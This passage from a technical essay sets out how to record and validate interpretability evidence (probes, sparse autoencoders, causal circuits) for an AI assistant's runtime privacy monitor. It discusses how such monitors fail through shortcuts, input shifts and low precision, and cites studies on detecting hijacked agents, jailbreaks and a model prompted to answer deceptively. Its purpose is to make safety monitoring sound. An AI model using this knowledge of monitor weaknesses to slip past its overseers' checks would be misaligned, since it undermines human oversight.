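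A feature inventory lists features from one sparse autoencoder. Each row has the feature's number, its direction, its label, the label's score, and texts on which the feature is active or wrongly inactive. The inventory must identify the sparse autoencoder. Another one trained on the same model can produce a different list, so a reference to "feature 4,112" is meaningless on its own. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were absent from a smaller one, so readers should not treat an inventory as a full list of the concepts in the trained model. The permitted claim is that a direction is active on a described class of texts, with stated exceptions.

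A causal subgraph records a circuit as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, and whose edges are the paths by which one component's output reaches another. To score a component, an analyst runs the trained model on a clean prompt and on a corrupt prompt that differs in one respect, such as "identity check: passed" and "identity check: failed". The analyst then repeats the clean run with that component's activation replaced by its value from the corrupt run, and measures how much the output changes.

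Doing this for every edge is slow, so many methods use an estimate:

s(u→v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

Here x_u and x′_u are the activations of component u in the clean and corrupt runs, L is the measure of behaviour, and the derivative measures how sensitive L is to the input of component v. One forward and one backward pass give estimates for all edges. These estimates are approximations, so the model kind should require a link to at least one actual intervention before an analyst may write that the circuit contributes to the behaviour.

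Parts of this format already exist. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) presents a software library in which thirteen circuit-finding algorithms all produce the same kind of record. Each record contains the task, a model identifier, the algorithm, the level of detail (whole components or single neurons), a score for each component, and the configuration. An architect could adopt this record as the technical core of a causal subgraph entry, but it was made for researchers and has no field for a stakeholder's concern, known failures or an expiry condition. In the library's published example, the user also identifies the trained model by name, which two versions can share.

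### The fields of an entry

All three model kinds can use the same nine fields: concern, claim, scope of inputs, location, method and settings, evidence, known failures, weights hash and expiry condition. The weights hash is a short code computed from the weights file. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash, so the hash identifies the model version more reliably than a name does.

An entry needs a separate field for method and settings because results can depend heavily on them. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because of their experimental methods. A reader who saw only the two conclusions would not have known this.

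For the evidence field, Lan and colleagues recommend a null baseline, which is a run of the same method where there is nothing to find. For instance, an analyst can shuffle the labels in a probe's training data. If the probe still scores well on the shuffled task, its score on the real task is weak evidence. Lan and colleagues also warn against cherry-picking and ask researchers to report negative cases. These belong under known failures.

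The evidence field also needs a line for assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that a good test score does not by itself establish a causal claim, because the inference depends on conditions that researchers seldom write down. For circuits, one such condition is that replacing an activation does not trigger a parallel route that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu want every causal paper to name its assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. In their audit of ten well-known papers, none had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. One person coded that audit, and the papers were selected deliberately rather than at random. A second audit of thirty papers also found no such sections, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were unlikely to find any. The evidence that the omission is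 widespread is therefore modest. The case for the extra line is stronger, because it takes only a sentence and gives an auditor a stated assumption to challenge.

The nine fields are a minimum, and completing them all can give a false sense of rigour. Lan and colleagues make the same point about their own guidelines, which they want to keep minimal and open to revision. Their precedent is a convention in biology that sets out the least researchers must report for others to interpret and repeat a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once.

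### One entry in full

The broadband company's assistant drafts each reply, and a monitor runs a probe on the draft before the customer sees it. If the draft seems to contain somebody else's personal data, the monitor holds it back. The entry for that probe could read as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry PRIV-03, version 1.2 (probe readout) |
|---|---|
| Concern | From the data-protection officer: does the monitor stop at least 90% of draft replies that contain another customer's address, phone number or payment details? |
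| Claim | From the activations at the location below, a linear probe can distinguish drafts that contain such data from drafts that do not. The entry makes no claim that the trained model uses this information. |
| Scope of inputs | English web chats about bills and faults, up to 2,000 tokens. Phone transcripts, attachments and other languages are out of scope. |
| Location | Residual stream after layer 18 of 32, at the last token of the draft |
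| Method and settings | Logistic regression with an L2 penalty of 0.01 (which discourages large weights) and random seed 7. Training data: 8,000 drafts, half of them with another customer's data. Threshold: 0.80, chosen on 1,000 further drafts. Links to the code, the data, and the probe file with its own hash. |
| Evidence | On 2,000 unseen drafts, AUC 0.98. The probe flags 930 of 1,000 drafts with the data and 20 of 1,000 without. With shuffled labels, AUC 0.51. Assumption: the disclosures that testers staged resemble real ones. |
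| Known failures | When a number appears in words ("double four seven"), the probe flags only 31 of 60 drafts. False alarms are common for customers with two addresses. Nobody has tested customers who deliberately try to evade the monitor. |
| Weights hash | SHA-256, 9f2c…e41a, for the company's further-trained weights in the 16-bit form that it runs |
| Expiry condition | Any change to the weights, the assistant's standing instructions or the kinds of chat in scope; otherwise 31 March 2027 |

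The claim is narrower than saying that the assistant "knows when it is leaking data", which a developer might want to write but would need an intervention to support. The monitor does not depend on the stronger claim, because it only has to read the information, whether or not the trained model uses it.

The probe caught 93% of the staged disclosures. With 1,000 drafts, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points either way, so the result is above the required 90%. This answers the officer's concern for disclosures like the staged ones. When numbers are written in words, the probe catches about half of the disclosures, and an officer who expects many of those should not accept the entry as it stands.

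The manager of the support team would read the same figures differently. Half of the test drafts contained another customer's data, but in live use the share would be tiny. If it were one in a thousand, then among 100,000 drafts the monitor would stop 93 of the 100 real disclosures and 1,998 (2%) of the 99,900 harmless replies. Only about 4% of the stopped drafts would be real disclosures. The AUC of 0.98 does not show this, so an entry should report the counts at the threshold in use and the mix of cases in the test.

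The open weights make this entry possible. The company runs the network itself and can record its activations, which a customer of a closed model usually can't do. An auditor can download the original model, but the hash is for the version the company trained further, so the auditor needs the company's file to repeat the test.

### Three rules that software can check

Clause 6.9 of the draft requires an architecture description to list its correspondences, the elements that each one connects, and the rules that apply to them. These three would suit the company's view:

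1. Every runtime monitor that reads activations corresponds to exactly one probe entry, and the layer, position, probe file and threshold in the monitor's configuration match that entry.
2. The weights hash in every current entry equals the hash that the server computes from the weights it loads.
3. Every concern that the description assigns to this viewpoint corresponds to at least one unexpired entry, or appears on a list of concerns that nobody has addressed yet.

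A short program can test all of them if the entries, the monitor's configuration and the server's log are machine-readable. Suppose an engineer raises the monitor's threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 because it is stopping too many harmless replies. The first rule now fails. The monitor may well work better for customers at the new setting, but the figure of 930 in 1,000 no longer applies, and the data-protection officer needs an updated figure.

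Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE draft, a rule is violated when a required correspondence is missing, so an architect cannot satisfy the rule by leaving out an awkward link. For each rule, the architect must also record either that it holds or all its known violations, so a description with a recorded violation can still conform. This is sensible for a live system, where some mismatch is likely on any given day and readers mainly need to know about it.

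Software engineers already run checks like these. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (Mamatin and Salov, 2026) describes a tool for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. The tool regularly reads selected facts about the running servers, compares them with the architect's model and reports the differences, but doesn't block or repair anything. Mamatin and Salov tried it on three example applications they chose, which shows that the approach can work but not how well it would catch arbitrary changes in a real company. The rules for the interpretability view would likewise detect mismatches and leave people to fix them.

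### Comparing a stated architecture with a learned one

The rules compare records with other records. A more ambitious check would compare the company's account of how the assistant works with what happens inside the trained model. *Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995) introduced a well-known software engineering method for the equivalent task with code.

An engineer first draws a high-level model of the software, with boxes for the main parts and arrows for the expected calls between them. A tool extracts the actual calls from the source code. The engineer then writes a map that assigns pieces of code to boxes, and a second tool uses the map to convert the extracted calls into arrows. Let H be the set of arrows that the engineer drew and M the set that came from the code. The tool sorts them into three groups:

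- convergences, H ∩ M: arrows that the engineer expected and the code contains
- divergences, M \ H: arrows that the code contains but the engineer did not expect
- absences, H \ M: arrows that the engineer expected but the code lacks

In the paper's main example, a developer who knew Unix memory management wanted to understand NetBSD's unfamiliar version, in an operating system of about 250,000 lines of code. The extraction produced over 15,000 calls. The map needed only seven lines, because one line could assign every file with "pager" in its name to the box called Pager. The tool found unexpected calls from the file system to the pager, and none of the calls the developer had expected from the pager to the file system. By studying the divergences, the developer worked out that the file system contained optimisations that rely on information from the pager. With the calls already extracted,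 the developer specified, computed and interpreted several such comparisons in a one-hour session.

The broadband company could use the same three categories. Suppose its documentation states that the assistant decides whether to disclose account details based only on the result of the identity check. The stated architecture then has one arrow, from that result to the decision to disclose. An analyst changes the result inside the trained model and observes the replies. If they change, the arrow is a convergence. If a confident tone in the customer's messages also makes disclosure more likely, that is a divergence, which the regulator would want to know about. If the result of the check has no effect, the arrow is an absence and the documentation is probably wrong.

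The comparison with code fails in several places, most seriously in extraction. Most calls can be read directly from the code, although extraction tools disagree about some cases, such as calls through pointers. In a transformer, the residual stream allows almost any component to affect any later one, so a list of possible connections would include nearly every pair of components. Analysts instead measure how much each connection matters on chosen prompts and discard connections below a cut-off. A different cut-off, set of prompts or replacement value can produce a different M. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that circuit evidence is not robust to such changes, even when every choice is defensible.

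The map is also much less reliable. The developer could trust a seven-line map of NetBSD because its programmers had named their files after what the code did. Attention heads have no such names, so "These three heads carry the result of the identity check" is a hypothesis, and if it is wrong, the tool will report divergences and absences that have nothing to do with the stated architecture. Murphy and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, since an absence could result from an incomplete map, but their tools let engineers look up the code that the map had left out. An analyst can also list the unmapped heads, but can learn little from the list about what they do.

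These two weaknesses make repeated revision riskier. Murphy and colleagues expected engineers to revise the map and the drawing many times. A Microsoft engineer studying Excel did so several times a day for four weeks and ended up with a map of almost 1,000 entries. In the NetBSD session, the extracted calls stayed fixed, so each revision had to fit the same facts. An analyst of a trained model can adjust the extraction as well as the drawing and the map until they agree, which makes the agreement much weaker evidence. The company should fix the extraction settings in advance and record how many it tried.

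When an analyst looks for a path and doesn't find one, the entry should report "not found with these settings". A path from the identity check to the decision, for example, may be missing, or it may lie just below the cut-off or run through a backup route that the test did not trigger.

Finally, the method must start from a stated architecture. For ordinary software, an engineer without one can use a reference architecture, which *Discovering the Relation Between Architectural Models and Reference Architectures* (2026) defines as a generic architecture that captures what systems of a certain class have in common. Cloud companies such as Amazon publish reference architectures as diagrams. Interpretability researchers have found some circuits that recur across models, but they have nothing close to a catalogue of reference architectures. Most trained models therefore have no H beyond a few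 sentences in the documentation, and the three categories are useful mainly for testing those sentences one at a time.

### Why a conforming view can be wrong

Suppose every disclosure the company's testers staged began with "The account holder at", and the probe learned to detect this phrase. The entry would still have all nine fields, a high AUC and a shuffled baseline near 0.5, and all three rules would hold. The view could conform fully to the standard while the monitor let real disclosures through.

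The standard does not settle whether the content is correct or complete, and the consistency checks that ISO/IEC/IEEE suggest would not reveal a probe that had learned the wrong thing. In the draft, ISO/IEC/IEEE add that the quality of an architecture and of its description is a matter for evaluation. A separate standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 42030, covers the evaluation of architectures, and *RAELM* (2026), a methodology for creating reference architectures, lists its 2019 edition. Conformance thus assures an auditor that the entry has a known form and records its concern, conventions and known problems. To learn whether the probe works, somebody has to test it on drafts that the testers did not write.

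The standard is strict about form, however. Clause 4 allows claims of conformance for five things: an architecture description, a description framework, a description language, a viewpoint and a model kind. The claimant must demonstrate that each meets its listed requirements. Tailoring is "neither required nor permitted", so an organisation cannot omit some requirements and claim conformance with the rest.

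*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes AAM/5C, a reference model for company IT systems in which software agents make and coordinate decisions. Goujon, who works at IBM France, describes the model's conformance to the architecture standard as "partial and declarative". By this account, the October 2026 text identifies stakeholders and concerns, declares four viewpoints, and gives reasons for its architecture decisions, but it lacks formal specifications of the viewpoints, rules for correspondences between views, and a record of the concerns it does not address.

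Goujon's list is more informative than a bare claim of conformance, and the text leaves the missing items to a later architecture description. But clause 4 has no category for partial conformance, and the missing items are the ones a reader would need to check the views against their conventions and against one another. The related standard for architecture processes, ISO/IEC/IEEE 42020, defines "tailored conformance", which may partly explain why people expect the same here.

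A viewpoint and a model kind can each conform separately, so a company can claim conformance for them before it is ready to do so for its whole architecture description. The broadband company could check its learned-mechanisms viewpoint and three model kinds against the final text of clause 8, then claim conformance for those and make no claim about the rest of the description until it was finished.

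## Validating entries based on probes and features

The broadband company's analyst can run four tests to check that PRIV-03's probe detects personal data and not a stock phrase such as "The account holder at". Starting with the one that takes the least work, they are: unseen data, control tasks, different kinds of input, and interventions. Features from a sparse autoencoder need other tests, because the autoencoder is trained without concept labels. The analyst has to work out what a feature responds to and then check that its name fits.

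### Unseen data and control tasks

The probe's formula is p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

averaged over the training drafts. Here y is 1 for a draft that contains another customer's data and 0 for a harmless one. Confident mistakes cost the most. If the probe gives a real disclosure a probability of 0.9, the loss for that draft is about 0.1, but at 0.01 it is about 4.6.

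A probe often has thousands of weights, so it can fit chance patterns in its training data. The analyst therefore tests it on drafts not used in training. Choosing a threshold also fits the probe to data, so it needs its own set of drafts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind handled this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, chose the best version and its threshold on validation data, and reported results on separate test data.

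Unseen drafts will not expose the phrase if the same testers wrote them, because those drafts will contain it too. Control tasks can help here. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in 2019 to separate what the activations contain from what a probe can learn by itself. The analyst keeps the activations and the probe design but changes the labels, trains a second probe, and calculates

selectivity = score on the real labels − score on the control labels.

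The simplest control is to shuffle the labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a probe that sorted inputs into three classes. Across thirteen models, the probe was right 69% to 91% of the time with the real labels and about 33% of the time with shuffled ones, which is what guessing would give.

PRIV-03's AUC of 0.51 on shuffled labels shows that the probe has not merely memorised its examples. But shuffling also breaks the link between a shortcut and the label, so a probe that depends entirely on the phrase "The account holder at" would also score near chance. The result is therefore no evidence against the probe relying on that phrase.

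A better control leaves the suspected shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes still outperformed the control by an average of 0.28 in AUC on one model and 0.26 on another.

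The monitor may be using wording as a shortcut. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends using as a control the strongest classifier that an analyst can build from surface differences between the two sets of examples. The company could train one on the words of the drafts alone. If it scored 0.97 and the probe scored 0.98, the test would mostly be measuring how the testers write.

### Different kinds of input

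A probe's good test score may not hold on other kinds of input, as the Gemini probes show. The simplest design, which scored every token and averaged the scores, missed about 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. The long prompts were mostly code, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. A short harmful request barely changes an average over that many tokens.

Kramár and colleagues tried several fixes. Training one design on long prompts reduced misses to about 1% but required 22 times the computing resources. Another design, trained only on short prompts, used the highest average from any ten-token window. It missed 3% of long attacks and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. A third missed under 2% of long attacks but wrongly flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. No design was best on every kind of input, so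 a single "robustness" score would have hidden differences that matter to a user.

Sometimes the shift has little effect on a probe's performance. In another Google DeepMind experiment, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect harmful intent, then tested it on datasets and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that were absent from its training data. The AUC was 0.999. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports worse results on a similar task. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another.

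An entry should name each shift the analyst tested and give the result at the threshold in use. For PRIV-03, useful tests would include drafts written by a different team, very long chats, and harmless replies full of the customer's own details. Updates to the trained model are another kind of shift. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that they can change the false-positive rate with little change in the AUC.

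### How many alarms are correct

With one disclosure in 1,000 drafts, only about 4% of PRIV-03's alarms would be correct. Suppose the company retrains the probe, which now catches 95% of disclosures, a figure known as recall, and flags 1% of harmless drafts. The share of alarms that are correct is the precision, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) writes as

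precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate).

With these numbers, about 9% of the drafts the monitor flags would contain a disclosure (0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999)). In 100,000 drafts, the monitor would catch 95 of 100 disclosures and also stop 999 harmless replies.

Perfect recall would barely raise precision, which would still be about 9%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise precision to 16%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, the analyst would need about 3,000 harmless drafts without a single false alarm, which is more data than PRIV-03 has.

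Published detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One had an AUC of 0.88, but when 2% of cases were attacks, it raised about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision was 12% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 4% when they were all difficult, so an entry that reports precision has to describe the harmless cases used to measure it.

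Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what the monitor does with flagged drafts. If it sends them to a slower, more accurate check, about 1,100 checks per 100,000 drafts may be worthwhile. If it blocks the replies, nearly 1,000 customers are wrongly denied an answer. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone and used the language model on less than a tenth of the inputs.

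### Information that the trained model does not use

A probe that passes all these tests shows that the information is present at layer 18. The trained model may still not use it, because the activations carry a great deal of information about the text and later layers don't have to use all of it. The probe may also compute part of the property itself. *Excess Separability* notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input. Barez and colleagues add that a probe may detect a correlate of the intended property, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech.

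*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested this on questions that a model had answered wrongly. A probe on the final layer picked out the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times the rate for guessing. In those cases, the right answer was available just before the model gave a wrong one.

A poor probe score is weak evidence that a location is unimportant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in a vision model that counts objects, swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

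To test use, analysts intervene. The common method removes the probe's direction from the activations,

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1, and measures how much the model's performance drops. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that neither a large drop nor a small one means what analysts usually take it to mean. Suppose the activations are just two numbers that both store the same fact, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Removing its direction leaves (0, y). If the model also reads the first number, its performance collapses. If it reads the second, nothing happens. In both cases the fact is still there, and a newly trained probe finds it at once.

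Jiang found this pattern in small networks that tracked properties such as how deeply brackets were nested. Probes retrained after the direction was removed recovered their original accuracy in every case checked, including one where the removal had reduced the network's task accuracy by almost a third.

Removing directions repeatedly is a better test than removing only one. The analyst trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. The analyst then runs the model without any of those directions and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, removing all the probe directions reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Some of these representations had looked unimportant when only one direction was removed.

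Jiang's models were tiny by current standards and did narrow tasks, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a customer-service assistant. The method also removes only what a linear probe can detect. But checking for leftover information takes only one more probe, and an analyst who skips this check cannot claim that the model depended on the information. Jiang also found that the layer where a probe worked best was several layers after the one where removing the probe's direction did the most damage, so analysts should not assume that the two layers are the same when they fill in an entry's location field.

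In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the direction of a single truth probe into features. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

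The gap was smaller, 12% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose features on half the data and tested them on the other half. The headline contrast therefore seems slightly overstated, although the order was the same in every repeat. The flips also didn't make the model honest. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from true to false and only four changed from false to true. The experiment supports an entry describing these features as affecting the answer, but calling them "the model's honesty mechanism" would be wrong.

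### What a sparse autoencoder describes and leaves out

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations h and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so z contains one number per feature, either zero or positive. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, and ĥ is the reconstruction. W_enc, W_dec and the offsets b and c are all learned. Training minimises

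‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in z. For GPT-2, a small language model, one such autoencoder reconstructs 768 activations from at most 64 of 3,072 features.

This formula does not reward a feature for matching a human concept. Researchers hope that features will match concepts anyway, because any one text involves few of the many concepts in a language. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain this reasoning in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* and note that early work found features with succinct meanings, such as Arabic text.

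A feature inventory describes the reconstruction ĥ but not the remainder, h − ĥ. Analysts usually report the remainder as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Even when this fraction is small, the remainder may contain something important. Smith and colleagues trained probes for harmful intent on both the original activations and the reconstruction. Using the reconstruction lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar kinds, so the autoencoder had discarded information that would help a safety monitor.

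The fraction of variance explained can also mislead, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) found. Many language models have a few enormous activations, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. At 99.9%, an autoencoder that reconstructs that direction perfectly but misses a third of everything else leaves only about 0.03% of the total variance unexplained. Delisle and Tan measured almost exactly this in Qwen-2.5-7B, where their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

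They also trained several autoencoders on each of ten models, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened after setting each one to zero, and counted a feature as shared if another run had one with a similar direction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Five of the ten models showed this pattern strongly.

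This happens because many different groups of features can add up to the same dominant direction. Within each group, the features' other components cancel out, so removing one feature means they no longer fully cancel, which does a lot of damage. An analyst who saw this large effect would reasonably conclude that the feature was important, when it was largely a product of random initialization.

Delisle and Tan's repair removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing autoencoder, analysts can instead leave features that align with this direction out of the ranking, which worked about as well. The problem barely appeared in the two Gemma models they tested or in autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty in the formula above. Many inventories will therefore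 not have this fault, but it is worth checking for. The entry should report the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction and whether important features recur when the analyst retrains the autoencoder.

### Testing a feature's name

Suppose the company's inventory contains feature 4,112, labelled "customer's phone number". The label is a hypothesis that the feature is active on all phone numbers and only on phone numbers.

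To test whether the feature is active only on phone numbers, the analyst collects texts on which it is active and counts how many contain one. Smith and colleagues point out that small activations often seem uninterpretable, so the sample should include weak activations as well as strong ones. The analyst should also try similar strings, such as order numbers, prices and dates. If the feature is active on those too, "long digit string" is a better name.

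Testing whether a feature is active on all texts about its subject requires texts chosen without looking at the feature's activations. The best-known cause of failure is absorption, in which a more specific feature is active in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may be inactive on algebra because a separate algebra feature is active instead. The texts where the mathematics feature is active would still all fit its label, so an inventory entry based only on those texts would not show readers the gap.

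Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such gaps are. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts on which it was active and had a language model write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts on which it was active. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the tested features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9, which would normally qualify them for an inventory. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

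The language model might have written poor imitations, so people judged 62 of the texts that had failed to activate their feature, without knowing which texts were which. They rated 79% of these as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real examples, so the failures seem to be genuine. Sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

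About 6% of well-scoring features failed badly. That is not disastrous, but the true figure could be higher because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that needed a longer context, which together made up 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries. Ten texts are also too few to validate an entry, since a feature that is active on all ten could still miss a quarter of cases.

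More importantly for an architecture description, the method tests the feature but not its label, because the language model is given only the example texts. If feature 4,112 responds only to British phone numbers, the new texts will contain British numbers and the sensitivity will be perfect, even though the label "customer's phone number" is wrong for customers with other numbers. The company's analyst should therefore run a second test with texts written from the data-protection officer's definition of a phone number.

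### From a feature's activity to its effect

Even an accurate feature name describes only when the feature is active. Analysts often pick features whose activity closely follows a behaviour, then assume that changing those features will change the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (October 2026) tested that assumption in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The example was chosen after the results were known, so it shows that a lower-ranked feature can have a larger effect, but not how often this happens.

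The main experiment used four language models with a sparse autoencoder each, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and simple arithmetic. Guo and colleagues selected features on about 7,000 prompts and tested them on another 1,755. For each intervention they made two predictions. One came from a regression of the model's output on the feature's activity. The other was the average of

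Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

over the prompts, where Δ(h) is the planned change to the activations and the gradient ∇F(h) measures how the output responds to small changes in each of them. They then removed the features and compared.

Where there was an effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, while the regression did so in only 17% to 35%. The regression looks worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. It read only the last text position, so it predicted no effect for any feature that was active only earlier. The regression's effect sizes were also far off, as the typical gradient-based effect was only 3% to 5% of what the regression implied.

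A correlation can still suggest which features to examine, as Guo and colleagues recommend, but an entry that says what a feature does to the output needs evidence from an intervention. The gradient is good for choosing which interventions to run, but it became unreliable for very large changes, so the analyst should report the effect measured at the size of change the claim covers.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

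Given these problems, the company might ask whether sparse autoencoders are worth using. Smith and colleagues argued against them in March 2025. They reasoned that if features capture the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few features should avoid relying on accidental patterns and work better on new inputs than an ordinary linear probe. They trained both kinds of probe to detect harmful intent on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 examples of unfamiliar kinds.

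Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar inputs. Probes with about 20 features fit the training data well but did worse on those inputs, and single features did not fit even the training data well. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap for single features. As other groups reported similar results, the team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

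*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers on 113 tasks, including cases with little data or wrong labels, and found no overall advantage for sparse autoencoders. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough method to compare against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported that autoencoders with parts frozen at random values performed within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when probes could use five features.

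Peng, Movva and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders by distinguishing the discovery of unknown concepts from the detection or control of known ones. In the studies with negative results, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or control. A linear probe can learn a known concept directly from labelled examples, while a sparse autoencoder starts at a disadvantage because its reconstruction can only lose information. When nobody knows which concept matters, there are no labels to train a probe on, but a sparse autoencoder can still list candidates. Researchers have used one this way to study which concepts in a headline predict its popularity.

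Google DeepMind's experience partly supports this. One of the features that best separated the team's harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team doubted it would have noticed this with linear probes alone. It then cleaned the data, which helped the linear probes as well. Google also released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of sparse autoencoders, in 2025, so its change of priorities was not a complete withdrawal.

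The distinction explains the results on known concepts well, but sparse autoencoders may not be the best tool for finding unknown ones. Kantamneni and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for accidental patterns in data and got similar results with simpler methods. The defence needs more comparisons in which researchers use both kinds of method to search for something they don't know in advance.

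In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose avoiding the dispute by training a model with a built-in layer of named concepts. Their 8-billion-parameter model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They work for Guide Labs, which has a stake in this approach. The broadband company would have to replace its trained model to benefit.

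For the company's existing model, the choice of tool depends on the concern. The data-protection officer has already said what the monitor must detect, so a linear probe is better for that. If a developer asks what else makes the assistant disclose account details, a sparse autoencoder could suggest possibilities. Each possibility would need its own tests before it went into the view.

### Wording the claim

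The table gives the strongest wording that each kind of evidence supports. All the numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Strongest wording for an entry | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on unseen drafts | "On 2,000 unseen drafts from the same testers, the probe flags 93% of disclosures and 2% of harmless drafts." | "The monitor detects disclosures." |
| Control tasks | "The probe's AUC is 0.11 higher than that of a classifier using only the words." | "The trained model represents privacy." |
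| Different kinds of input | "At the same threshold, the probe flags 410 of 500 disclosures written by a second team." | "The probe is robust." |
| Removal of one direction | "Removing this direction at layer 18 changes 12% of replies." | "The trained model needs this information." |
| Removal until no linear probe beats chance | "Without the linearly readable information at layer 18, accuracy falls by 40%, against 2% for random directions." | "This is the mechanism." |
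| Texts that activate a feature | "The feature is active on texts that raters describe as containing phone numbers." | "This is the phone number feature." |
| Tests of a feature's name | "Of 300 texts that activate the feature, 94% contain a phone number. It is active on 81% of 300 independently chosen phone numbers." | "The feature tracks phone numbers." |
| Intervention on a feature | "Setting the feature to zero lowers the probability of disclosure from 0.30 to 0.22 on these prompts." | "The feature causes disclosures." |
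| No finding | "No linear probe at layer 18 beat chance on this data." | "The trained model does not have this information." |

An entry should not combine a probe's accuracy with the results of an intervention on a feature just because the probe and the feature have the same name. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, only two of the 16 features closest to the truth probe were also among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. If the company wants to claim that the assistant uses the information its monitor's probe reads, the analyst has to intervene on that information.

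## Validating entries based on circuits

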